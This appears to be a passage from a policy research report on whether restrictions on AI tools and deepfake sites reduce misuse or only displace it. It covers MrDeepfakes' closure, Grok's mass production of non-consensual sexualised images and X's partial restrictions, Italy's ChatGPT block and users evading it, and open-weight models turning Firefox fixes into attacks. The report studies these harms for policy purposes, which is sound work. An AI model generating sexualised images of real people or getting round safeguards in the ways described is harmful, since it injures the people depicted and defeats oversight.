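| Forum B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Forum B, digitally altered photos: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
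| Forum B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| Request board: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

(A new contributor is someone who had posted nothing in the previous two months.)

The request board had only ten usable sections, so its P value could not fall below 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the result as significant because it reached that minimum, but it does not meet the usual 5% threshold. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the extra posts equal about 23% of all posts in Forum A's deepfake section during the study, 15% of those on the request board and 5% of those in Forum B's AI section.

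### Migration or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mostly moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it. In their data, no section of these three forums shows a significant drop, which is good reason to doubt that activity there fell. The evidence that the extra activity came from MrDeepfakes is much weaker.

MrDeepfakes was probably too small to account for the rise in posts on the three forums. An earlier study cited in the paper counted 48,734 posts on the site from 1,880 contributors, or about 130 a week over its seven years. The three forums together gained about 4,100 posts a week, or 95,000 over the 23 weeks, nearly twice the site's total. Even if MrDeepfakes had been ten times as busy when it closed and all its posting had moved to the forums, that would explain less than a third of the rise. This comparison is rough, because the request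 board's count includes replies and comments. MrDeepfakes also had many visitors who never posted there, and some of them may have started posting elsewhere.

Four-fifths of the extra posts were on the request board, where the targets were mostly private individuals, often described by users as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. MrDeepfakes did not allow such targets, so it could not have been meeting that demand. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined the same board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and found 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. About 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites. The 56% figure is approximate because the classifier was right for 88 of 100 test images, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain.

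Forum A is a more plausible destination, because it also requires its targets to be well known. However, activity there began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis as if the change had happened on 16 March. If activity had matched the control until the vote, adding those six weeks should have lowered the average gap from 737 posts a week to about 585. It rose to 763 instead, so the increase on Forum A evidently started before MrDeepfakes closed.

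They suggest two reasons for the early rise. Users may have moved in advance because they were following the bill, which the US Senate had already passed. Or they may have reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to complete an assessment of illegal content by 16 March. In either case, regulation, not the closure, would have caused the displacement. Forum A ignores removal requests as far as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could tell, so users worried about new rules had a reason to choose it. If images did move there, the people pictured would find it harder to get them taken down, which would raise r.

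The timing on the other forums is also a problem. People who had lost their usual site would presumably have looked for another within days, but on Forum B, posts tagged as AI-generated dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply until mid-July. The request board was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. It had been trailing its synthetic control before the outage and overtook it afterwards. The sections in the control had the same outage, so the outage alone can't explain the gap, but it makes the start of the rise hard to date.

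A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that AI tools improved during 2025, making convincing fake images and videos easier to produce. That helped only the deepfake sections, which would probably have grown faster than the others even without a new law or a closure. The study can't distinguish this growth from migration, because both would widen the gap.

Another problem with the Forum B data is that users choose their own tags. Someone who became nervous about the law might have switched from tagging posts as celebrity fakes to tagging them as AI-generated. That would produce the table's rise in the AI-generated tag and fall in the celebrity-fake tag, although the fall is not statistically significant.

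The figures also leave out MrDeepfakes itself, so they can't show whether the closure raised or lowered total activity. Suppose the site had 300 posts a week when it closed, and 100 of them moved to Forum A while the other 200 were never made. If Forum A also grew by 637 posts a week for other reasons, the study would show a gap of 737, even though the closure had prevented two-thirds of the site's posts.

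The study covers only the early effects of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its data end in September 2025, so they include the Act's announcement and the first months of its criminal penalties, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up their systems for removing images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the forums were removing images during the study period. At most, the findings suggest that the threat of the law did not visibly deter people on sites that were not yet enforcing it.

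### Other banned communities

MrDeepfakes was itself a replacement, opened in 2018 a week after Reddit banned a forum for face-swapped pornography. Studies of other banned communities have found that replacements usually appear, but are often smaller and sometimes nastier.

Reddit closed two large communities in 2015, one for mocking fat people and one for racist abuse. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that more of their members than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the communities they moved to didn't become more hateful. That looks like desistance, or even diffusion of benefits, but the study counted only what people wrote on Reddit, not what the departed members did on other sites.

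In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two banned Reddit communities to the websites they moved to. One community was for Donald Trump's supporters and the other was for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. For that group, s in the formula was below 1 and r was probably above 1.

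Some of that behaviour came back to Reddit. In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior From Fringe Platforms*, Russo and colleagues (2023) compared Reddit users from banned communities who also joined a replacement site with similar users who did not. Those who joined became more toxic on Reddit, and the effect grew with time. Reddit would have missed this increase if it had only checked that the banned forums were gone.

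A campaign against a long-running harassment forum in late 2022 is the closest case to MrDeepfakes, because technology companies withdrew services the forum depended on. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) reports that the forum went on and off line for several weeks and some of its activity moved to a messaging app, but members returned once the campaign lost momentum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list this study among those with results like their own, and the campaign did fail to close the forum. However, the forum's posts, active users and traffic ended up at about half their earlier level, a substantial fall even though everyone involved regarded the restriction as defeated.

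Closures have also pushed activity abroad. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed two weeks after the US Congress passed a pair of laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on foreign sites outside US jurisdiction.

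Each of these restrictions removed a meeting place but left its members able to continue elsewhere with the same skills and interests. Members of a deepfake forum also keep their software, because closing a website cannot take back open-weight models. According to Cui and colleagues, one family of open-weight image models made over 40% of the images on the request board, and one open-weight video model made two-thirds of the videos.

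### Grok after the paywall and the ban

X restricted Grok, a tool that made images in public. Grok's account posted 4.4 million images in nine days. Conger and colleagues ran AI classifiers on 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. They estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 65%, or about 3 million images over 11 days, based on a random sample of 20,000. The campaign group counted images of men and children as well as women, and images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. It did not analyse the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

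Conger and colleagues report that the number of images dropped significantly after the paywall of 9 January, but they do not say by how much. According to AI Forensics, verified accounts, which on X are mostly paying ones, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those accounts kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by roughly 78%.

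The share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% to under 10%. For every 100 images before the paywall, 53 of them of this kind, there would have been about 22 afterwards, at most two of them of this kind. That would be a fall of around 96% on the public account within a week. The estimate assumes that few people subscribed to continue and that subscribers used the tool as much as before. It also attributes any decline from users getting bored to the restrictions.

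The ban on editing real people into revealing clothing came after most of this decline. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X also stopped people from generating images of real people in swimwear or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether a few days earlier. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes.

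Later evidence shows that misuse continued, but not how much. Reuters investigations found Grok still producing sexualised images of people without their consent in early February, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). The 3% that Fontana and colleagues measured in February and March was an average of daily shares that were mostly in the low single digits but passed 4% on several days and 6% once, so misuse was not confined to one burst.

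Requests to put someone in swimwear, which X had singled out in its ban, made up only 5% of the confirmed cases in Fontana and colleagues' data. Most involved other changes to clothing or exposure, often several in one conversation. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research group, covered an hour of abusive requests on 7 January, before any restriction. More than half of these requests used similar or repeated wording. Banning the most common requests may have led some users to vary them, but the comparison is only suggestive, because CIR searched by keyword, which favours repeated wording, and Fontana and colleagues collected a broader sample.

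Nine accounts made 20% of the remaining confirmed cases, as one would expect if a paywall turns away casual users more than committed ones. CIR points out that payment also makes users easier to trace and makes it harder for them to return after a ban, although X accepts some cryptocurrency payments. X could therefore have used the paywall to find and remove the heaviest users.

X introduced a series of partial restrictions rather than a single one whose effect researchers could follow. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, claiming that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).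 If that is right, the company had a commercial reason to make its restrictions no stricter than necessary.

### Where Grok's users could have gone

The easiest alternatives were the same company's Grok app and website. On the day the paywall took effect, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images without a subscription. CIR found that the Grok website did not require a login.

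People did use these routes to make sexual images. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. But many of these images may show invented people, which is lawful in most places, and AI Forensics had no earlier count for comparison. The safeguards were also inconsistent, because Grok refused when Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked it for a sexual image the next day.

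Victims' reports can cover images from any tool, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of abuse. Victims may not learn for months about images made in private, and the number of reports depends heavily on how platforms handle them. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images on X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as breaches of copyright. Victims who expect nothing to happen have little reason to report, so a fall in reports could mean that abuse has fallen or that fewer victims expect a response.

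The one comparison with rival sites comes from the height of the craze in early January, when the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over 24 hours. Grok's account was posting about 6,700 sexualised or "undressed" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them, according to TechSpot. If all of Grok's misuse had moved to those sites, their output would have grown about 85-fold, and anyone monitoring them would have noticed. A count like this would miss a move to private apps.

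The Grok and MrDeepfakes figures differ partly because researchers looked in different places. The Grok counts cover the restricted account but almost none of the places its users might have gone, so they mostly reflect e, the share of misuse that continued on the account. The forum study covers sites that displaced users might have moved to but not the site that closed, so its figures reflect s × r, mixed with several years' growth in AI image-making.

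The restrictions also differed in how easily users could replace what they lost. The forums that remained after MrDeepfakes closed offered much the same images, often free. Nothing else combined image-making with an instant audience the way Grok's account did.

The scale of the craze is a reason to think that many of them gave up. "Undressing" websites and apps were available throughout 2025, but millions of images appeared only when X made the process free, public and nearly effortless. People whom the older sites had never attracted are unlikely to have moved to them in large numbers when Grok became harder to use, although the craze may have made this more likely by teaching many people that such tools exist. Cui and colleagues' study of the request board began 18 days after the paywall, at about the right time to catch new arrivals from X, but it has no count from before January, so it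 can't show whether there were any.

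## Where blocked AI users go: another model, an older tool or nothing

No published study seems to have tracked what people did after an AI tool refused their request. The closest evidence is about software developers in Italy, lawful users who lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Researchers could study them because much of their work leaves a public, dated record.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

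On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block was sudden and covered one country, so researchers could compare Italian developers with those in nearby countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. The drop was in releases of finished versions of programs, which happened on about 2.4% of developer-days, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation.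 Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and developers without an organisation showed none on any measure.

The two economists replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and the halving does not appear in it. The new paper covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant change in overall output in the four working days after the block. For two days, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners couldn't spot, and another is that it was a distraction.

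Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Output fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the others, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky's result for beginners. *Beyond Code* is the better guide to the block as a whole because it covers a longer period, although output clearly dropped only in the first and last of the block's four weeks. The average loss was probably a few per cent, and a halving of output is very unlikely.

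Some Italians evaded the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. Google searches about tools for bypassing blocks jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three. Use of one such tool stayed about 9% above its expected level all week. These figures don't count the people who got back into ChatGPT, so we can't use them to tell how common evasion was or to calculate *e*.

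Evasion also makes the 6.4% hard to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues checked for it by analysing only the first week, when they assumed few people had evaded the block, and the result barely changed. But the search figures suggest that many people looked for a way around it immediately. If many of them found one, the effect on developers of losing ChatGPT completely would have been larger than 6.4%.

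Bonabi and colleagues also looked for switching to another AI tool. GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes lines of code, still worked in Italy and fully supported only some programming languages. If developers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in those languages. It fell by 5.2% there and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that few people switched. The gap is well within the margin of error, but it points in the direction that switching would produce, so the test can't rule out a moderate amount. (A second measure, developers' use of languages new to them, points the other way.)

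The two teams disagree about whether Italians could have switched to a rival chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give a better-documented account, in which Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, both after the block. Developers who lost ChatGPT mostly had to evade the block, go back to search engines and forums, or wait. Most of their work continued, which suggests that evasion and older methods together replaced most of what ChatGPT, then a few months old, had given them.

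### Why developers are an imperfect guide to misusers

Professional misusers are probably more likely than developers to evade a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid staff to use tools that get round blocks, but a criminal gang has no such rule. Many scam-compound workers already hid their location from ChatGPT.

Casual misusers, by contrast, may be less likely to persist than developers with deadlines. People who joined the craze for altering photographs on X did not need to do it for work. The Italian figures may therefore understate evasion by committed misusers and overstate persistence among casual ones, so no single adjustment would make them fit both groups.

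The type of restriction matters too. Italy's block covered all of ChatGPT for everyone in the country, and users could expect it to end, while a refusal covers one request and leaves the rest of the tool available. Developers also had good older methods for the same work, whereas a harasser who goes back to photo editing needs a lot of time and skill.

The main change since 2023 is that a person who loses access to a hosted model can now choose among many others, including some that no provider can switch off.

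### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how far open-weight models trail the best hosted models open to the public. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On a separate index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

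Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than they do in general. Epoch AI estimates the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), so a limit on hacking help can matter for longer than the general figure suggests.

The estimates also depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models train towards the public tests, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The gap also changes quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts it at about ten months in December 2024 and two to three and a half months by mid-2026.

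If a company withholds a new hacking ability from its hosted model but no open-weight developer does, misusers get that ability about six or seven months later than they otherwise would, by Epoch AI's estimate. Like the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, the restriction delays misuse, and its value depends on what happens in the meantime. Software makers can use the time to find and fix weaknesses. A delay helps victims of image abuse much less, because nobody can use it to make photographs harder to alter.

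Developers of open-weight models can restrict them before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

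The drop may have been so small because hacking uses much the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Still, the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and if those were the hardest tasks, the loss is more serious than it looks. Once people can download a model, removing material from its training also has an advantage over making it refuse, because a model that refuses still has the ability, while someone who wants the missing knowledge has to train the model again.

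### Would misusers switch?

Misusers blocked from one model may not move to another, even if it is just as capable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, considers a company that drops a safeguard because a rival's model is just as capable and less protected. Total misuse stays the same only if misusers know about the rival's model, can move to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

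Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely. Misusers may just use the best-known model. Moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can take computing power and technical skill. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. If they are right, a safeguard on a popular model prevents some misuse even when an equally capable alternative is free to download.

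Their brief gives reasoning but no data on misusers, and the measured cases elsewhere are less encouraging. Customers of attack-for-hire websites soon found new sellers after the police takedowns. But switching between near-identical websites is much easier than setting up a model on one's own machine. It is more like switching to another hosted chatbot with weaker safeguards.

### Who bears the cost of limits on hosted models

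The cybersecurity researcher Joshua Saxe thinks that restricting hosted models mostly hurts the people who defend computer systems. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he argues that AI that can find software weaknesses helps whichever side adopts it faster. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers have less to gain because they can already break into almost any organisation without AI.

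Saxe thinks attackers also have alternatives. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safeguards. They also have good reason to avoid hosted models, where staff watch for abuse and close accounts. Saxe therefore thinks limits on hosted models mainly restrict defenders, and would make the strongest security abilities widely available in those models, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

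His claim that attackers will avoid hosted models is too strong for fraud, since scam workers use ChatGPT daily. It is more plausible for expert hackers, who can run their own models and have more to lose if a provider sees what they are doing.

If open-weight models are good enough that attackers lose little by switching to them, defenders could switch too, and a limit on hosted models would do them little harm. Saxe partly answers this argument. He thinks it is dangerous for companies to run Chinese-controlled models on their servers, and Chinese developers make the best open-weight ones. Defenders who share that worry can't switch as freely as attackers can, so the limit would burden them more because of their caution, not because of what the models can do.

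Epoch AI's research index, *Open-weight models*, lists a report published on 29 October 2026, after Saxe's essay, on the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This supports one half of Saxe's case, since attackers evidently do have capable models that no provider monitors. It weakens the other half, because the defenders here had found and fixed the weakness first but still exposed their users by publishing the fix.

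Anderljung and Hazell, writing for GovAI, use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the way measures against misuse also block lawful use. The earlier a measure acts, the more lawful use it tends to block. A filter that blocks all text about violence, for example, would also stop people analysing violent novels. They therefore prefer measures that act after the misuse. They see limits on access as more justified when the possible harm is especially severe, when those later measures work poorly on their own, and when the limits can be aimed at misusers. For example, a developer could monitor outputs and reduce access for users who repeatedly produce inappropriate material.

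Saxe's monitoring and rapid response are much the same as restricting individual users, since they end with a provider cutting someone off. The disagreement is over limits that apply to everyone. Saxe's argument there depends on defenders being able to use the same ability to protect people, as they can with finding weaknesses in software. It does not apply to faking sexual images, because the victim gains nothing from having the tool too. It also does not carry over easily to biological weapons, where the harm could be far greater and a defence could take much longer to build.

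In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order fails Anderljung and Hazell's test of aim about as badly as a restriction can. It is also a poor natural experiment, because it left researchers no unaffected customers for comparison.

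By the formula from the start, a restriction is worthwhile if the harm it removes, H × (1 − e − s × r), exceeds the loss to lawful users. Suppose the misuse would do 100 units of harm, lawful users would lose 30 units from the restriction, a tenth of attempts evade it and eight-tenths switch to an alternative. If the alternative does half as much harm per attempt (r = 0.5), the restriction removes 50 units and is worthwhile. If the alternative does 90% as much, the restriction removes only 18 units and is not. As open-weight models catch up, r rises, and a restriction that was worthwhile at first may no longer be, as with the controls on cold medicines.

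### The marginal-risk framework

People on both sides of this dispute need to know how much a particular model adds to existing risks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating this for open-weight models and applies them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding weaknesses in software | Faking sexual images |
|---|---|---|
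| 1. Identify the threat, including who would act and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states automate the search for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models | Attackers have long had automated tools | People have long used photo editing, and one automated service had already made over 100,000 images |
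| 3. Describe the existing defences | Several layers of security, and rewards for reporting weaknesses | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful misuse, and providers of hosted models would also struggle to spot it | Vast numbers of images, and non-experts can now depict specific people |
| 5. Judge how easily society can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
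| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |
| Conclusion in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Each step can change the conclusion. A study that stops at the first step might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and conclude that it is a threat. At the second step, the researcher would note that the same information is on the internet. The fifth step can reverse the conclusion again, if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said each was too limited on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not say the studies were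 wrong.

The conclusion on software is now out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful misuse of open-weight models to find weaknesses. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81% show that the ability now exists, but not how often criminals use it. It is also less safe to assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, since an order like the one in June can take those tools away. These changes are a reason to repeat the steps rather than abandon them, because Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved.

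The framework's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't settle whether to release the model. They also note that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

Researchers and governments widely accept the idea of judging the risks of openness by marginal risk, but few apply it thoroughly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on this approach. Yet according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

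Real attacks would provide better evidence, and some researchers have prepared for them. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may occur, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. An actual attack could prove these predictions wrong, which is seldom possible with an estimate of marginal risk.

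### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection to marginal risk concerns the baseline a new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is the world without modern AI, for instance with 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a riskier one.

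Suppose every company follows a rule that a new model may add no more than 5% to the current risk. After ten releases that each add 5%, the risk has grown by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without anyone breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected. It also reports that developers use many different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models, which makes the rise harder to see.

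Rivals' models are the most contentious choice. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in some way. OpenAI's policy let it relax a safeguard if a rival released an equally dangerous model without one, provided the total risk did not rise meaningfully. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful company can lower the others' standards towards its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies might behave recklessly before any rival does, because each expects the others to.

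Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who worked in five asbestos mines over his career, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that protecting its workers would not have saved him, because his exposure at the other four would still have been fatal. Some courts would hold all five owners liable.

The right baseline depends on whether the decision covers one tool or all of them. If ten tools are equally capable and misusers who lose one always move to another, restricting a single tool prevents nothing, as a post-AI baseline correctly predicts. Restricting all ten might push everyone back to an older method that does 30% as much harm, which would prevent 70% of the total. Only a pre-AI baseline shows that reduction, and a company deciding alone has no reason to look for it.

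Open-weight models limit how much such joint action can achieve. Once people have downloaded a model with a given ability, no agreement among companies can take that ability away. Companies and governments can still choose whether to restrict abilities that no open-weight model has yet. In cybersecurity, those are roughly the abilities gained in the last six or seven months.

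## What the older studies imply for AI harassment, fraud and weapons

Nobody has measured e, s and r for any AI harm, so for now estimates have to rely on older cases. An older case is a good guide if its offenders had similar motives and an equally close substitute, and its suppliers had as much to gain from adapting. The table pairs each AI harm with the older case it most resembles on these points. Harassment and fraud have two rows each because casual and committed offenders often responded differently to the older restrictions.

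| AI harm | Closest older case | Motive | Nearest substitute | Do suppliers profit from adapting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes by casual users | Britain's change to non-toxic gas | Weak or short-lived: curiosity, showing off | Apps and websites, for those who look | Yes, app makers and site owners |
| Sexual deepfakes by committed users | Police takedowns of attack-for-hire sites | Strong: revenge, status or money | Very close: other forums, open-weight models | Yes, though many people help for free |
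| Fraud by beginners | Limits on cold medicines, which closed small drug laboratories | Money, with little invested so far | Another chatbot, or cruder messages | Yes |
| Fraud by organised gangs | The same limits, which left large importers untouched | Strong and constant | Another AI tool, or more workers | Yes, and gangs employ their own technicians |
| Biological and similar weapons | Airport metal detectors | Very strong, but in very few people | Web search, open-weight models, ordinary weapons | Hardly, because buyers are so few |

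### Harassment

Many people who make sexual deepfakes seem to have fairly weak motives. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues. Of these, 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such images without consent. Those who made them mostly wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, though 22% wanted to ruin someone's reputation and 12% wanted money. The last two groups may overlap.

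Only 1.4% admitted doing the same with images altered without AI, although the survey asked about their whole adult lives and easy AI tools are only a few years old. Many of those who used AI would probably never have bothered with photo editing. In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, Professor Flynn, who studied people who had made such images, similarly thinks the new tools give "access and motivation to a broader range of people".

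The survey relies on what people will admit, and its respondents may not be typical of the heaviest users. More of them said they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%), whereas about 81% of the people targeted in Fontana and colleagues' Grok data appeared to be women.

To turn these motives into an estimate, assume that a tenth of casual users' attempts evade a restriction, a fifth switch to something half as harmful, and the rest never happen. For committed users, assume that half evade it, two-fifths switch, and the alternative does 80% as much harm. Then the harm removed is

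casual: 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80

committed: 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18

All six inputs are assumptions, but the older studies offer a rough check on them. Those studies often report what share of the fall in a restricted method was offset by other methods, which here is s × r/(1 − e). The assumed figures for casual users give an offset of 11%. The measured offset was about 5% after Sri Lanka's second round of pesticide bans, about 22% after the Swiss army reform, and at most about 22% in the British gas case after 1963.

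Too and colleagues' counts suggest a somewhat higher upper limit on the offset for restrictions at single sites, which resemble a restriction on one AI tool. Deaths at the protected sites fell by about 60 a year and deaths by the same method anywhere fell by about 42, so up to 29% of the fall may have moved elsewhere. The two counts come from overlapping but different sets of studies, and population growth probably inflates the 29% figure. If e stays at 0.1, offsets between 5% and 29% mean that a restriction removes 64% to 86% of casual users' harm. Estimates of the offset for gun suicides under US waiting periods vary far more, from 3% to more than 80%.

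People who harass someone as a joke have much weaker motives than people in a suicidal crisis, so they should be less likely to switch methods. But nobody was advertising a replacement for household gas. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 apps that could undress people in photographs, all available to test accounts registered to a 13-year-old. Together, the apps had made $3.9 billion. Some of that money must come from lawful use, because many of the apps turned up in searches for ordinary photo and video editors, but their makers clearly have a financial incentive to keep their customers.

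*1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes a survey of young people in which 2% admitted making deepfake nudes. Most of the young people who had made them learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media. If a restriction covers one chatbot but leaves these channels open, s could be much higher than 0.2. If s were 0.6, with nothing else changed, the restriction would remove 60% of the harm casual users cause instead of 80%.

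CIR is more optimistic, noting that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, have been "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok. That fits the view that casual users give up easily. But those tools make images in private, so their misuse would be less visible even if it were equally common.

For committed users, the assumed figures imply that switching offsets 64% of the fall. This is similar to methamphetamine, where imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the effect of precursor controls on American prices, although prices don't measure harm. After the first police action against attack-for-hire sites, attacks returned to normal within about six weeks, so even 18% may be too hopeful.

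Restricted AI undressing tools have close substitutes. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test in which seven of nine leading image tools on a large site for sharing AI models undressed a woman in a photograph when given a plain request. Cutting off payments may not do much either, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies in which sellers of objectionable content who lost payment services switched to cryptocurrency or sold elsewhere.

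How much harm a restriction removes depends on who causes it. If casual users cause a share *c* of the harm, the restriction removes 0.18 + 0.62*c* of the total. That is 74% when casual users cause nine-tenths of the harm, 49% when they cause half, and 24% when they cause a tenth.

Repeat users accounted for 56% of cases in Fontana and colleagues' data. If they are the committed group, the restriction removes 45% of the harm. However, these data come from after X introduced its paywall, when many casual users had presumably left. Casual users probably accounted for a larger share of cases during the craze, so the restriction would have removed more of the harm then.

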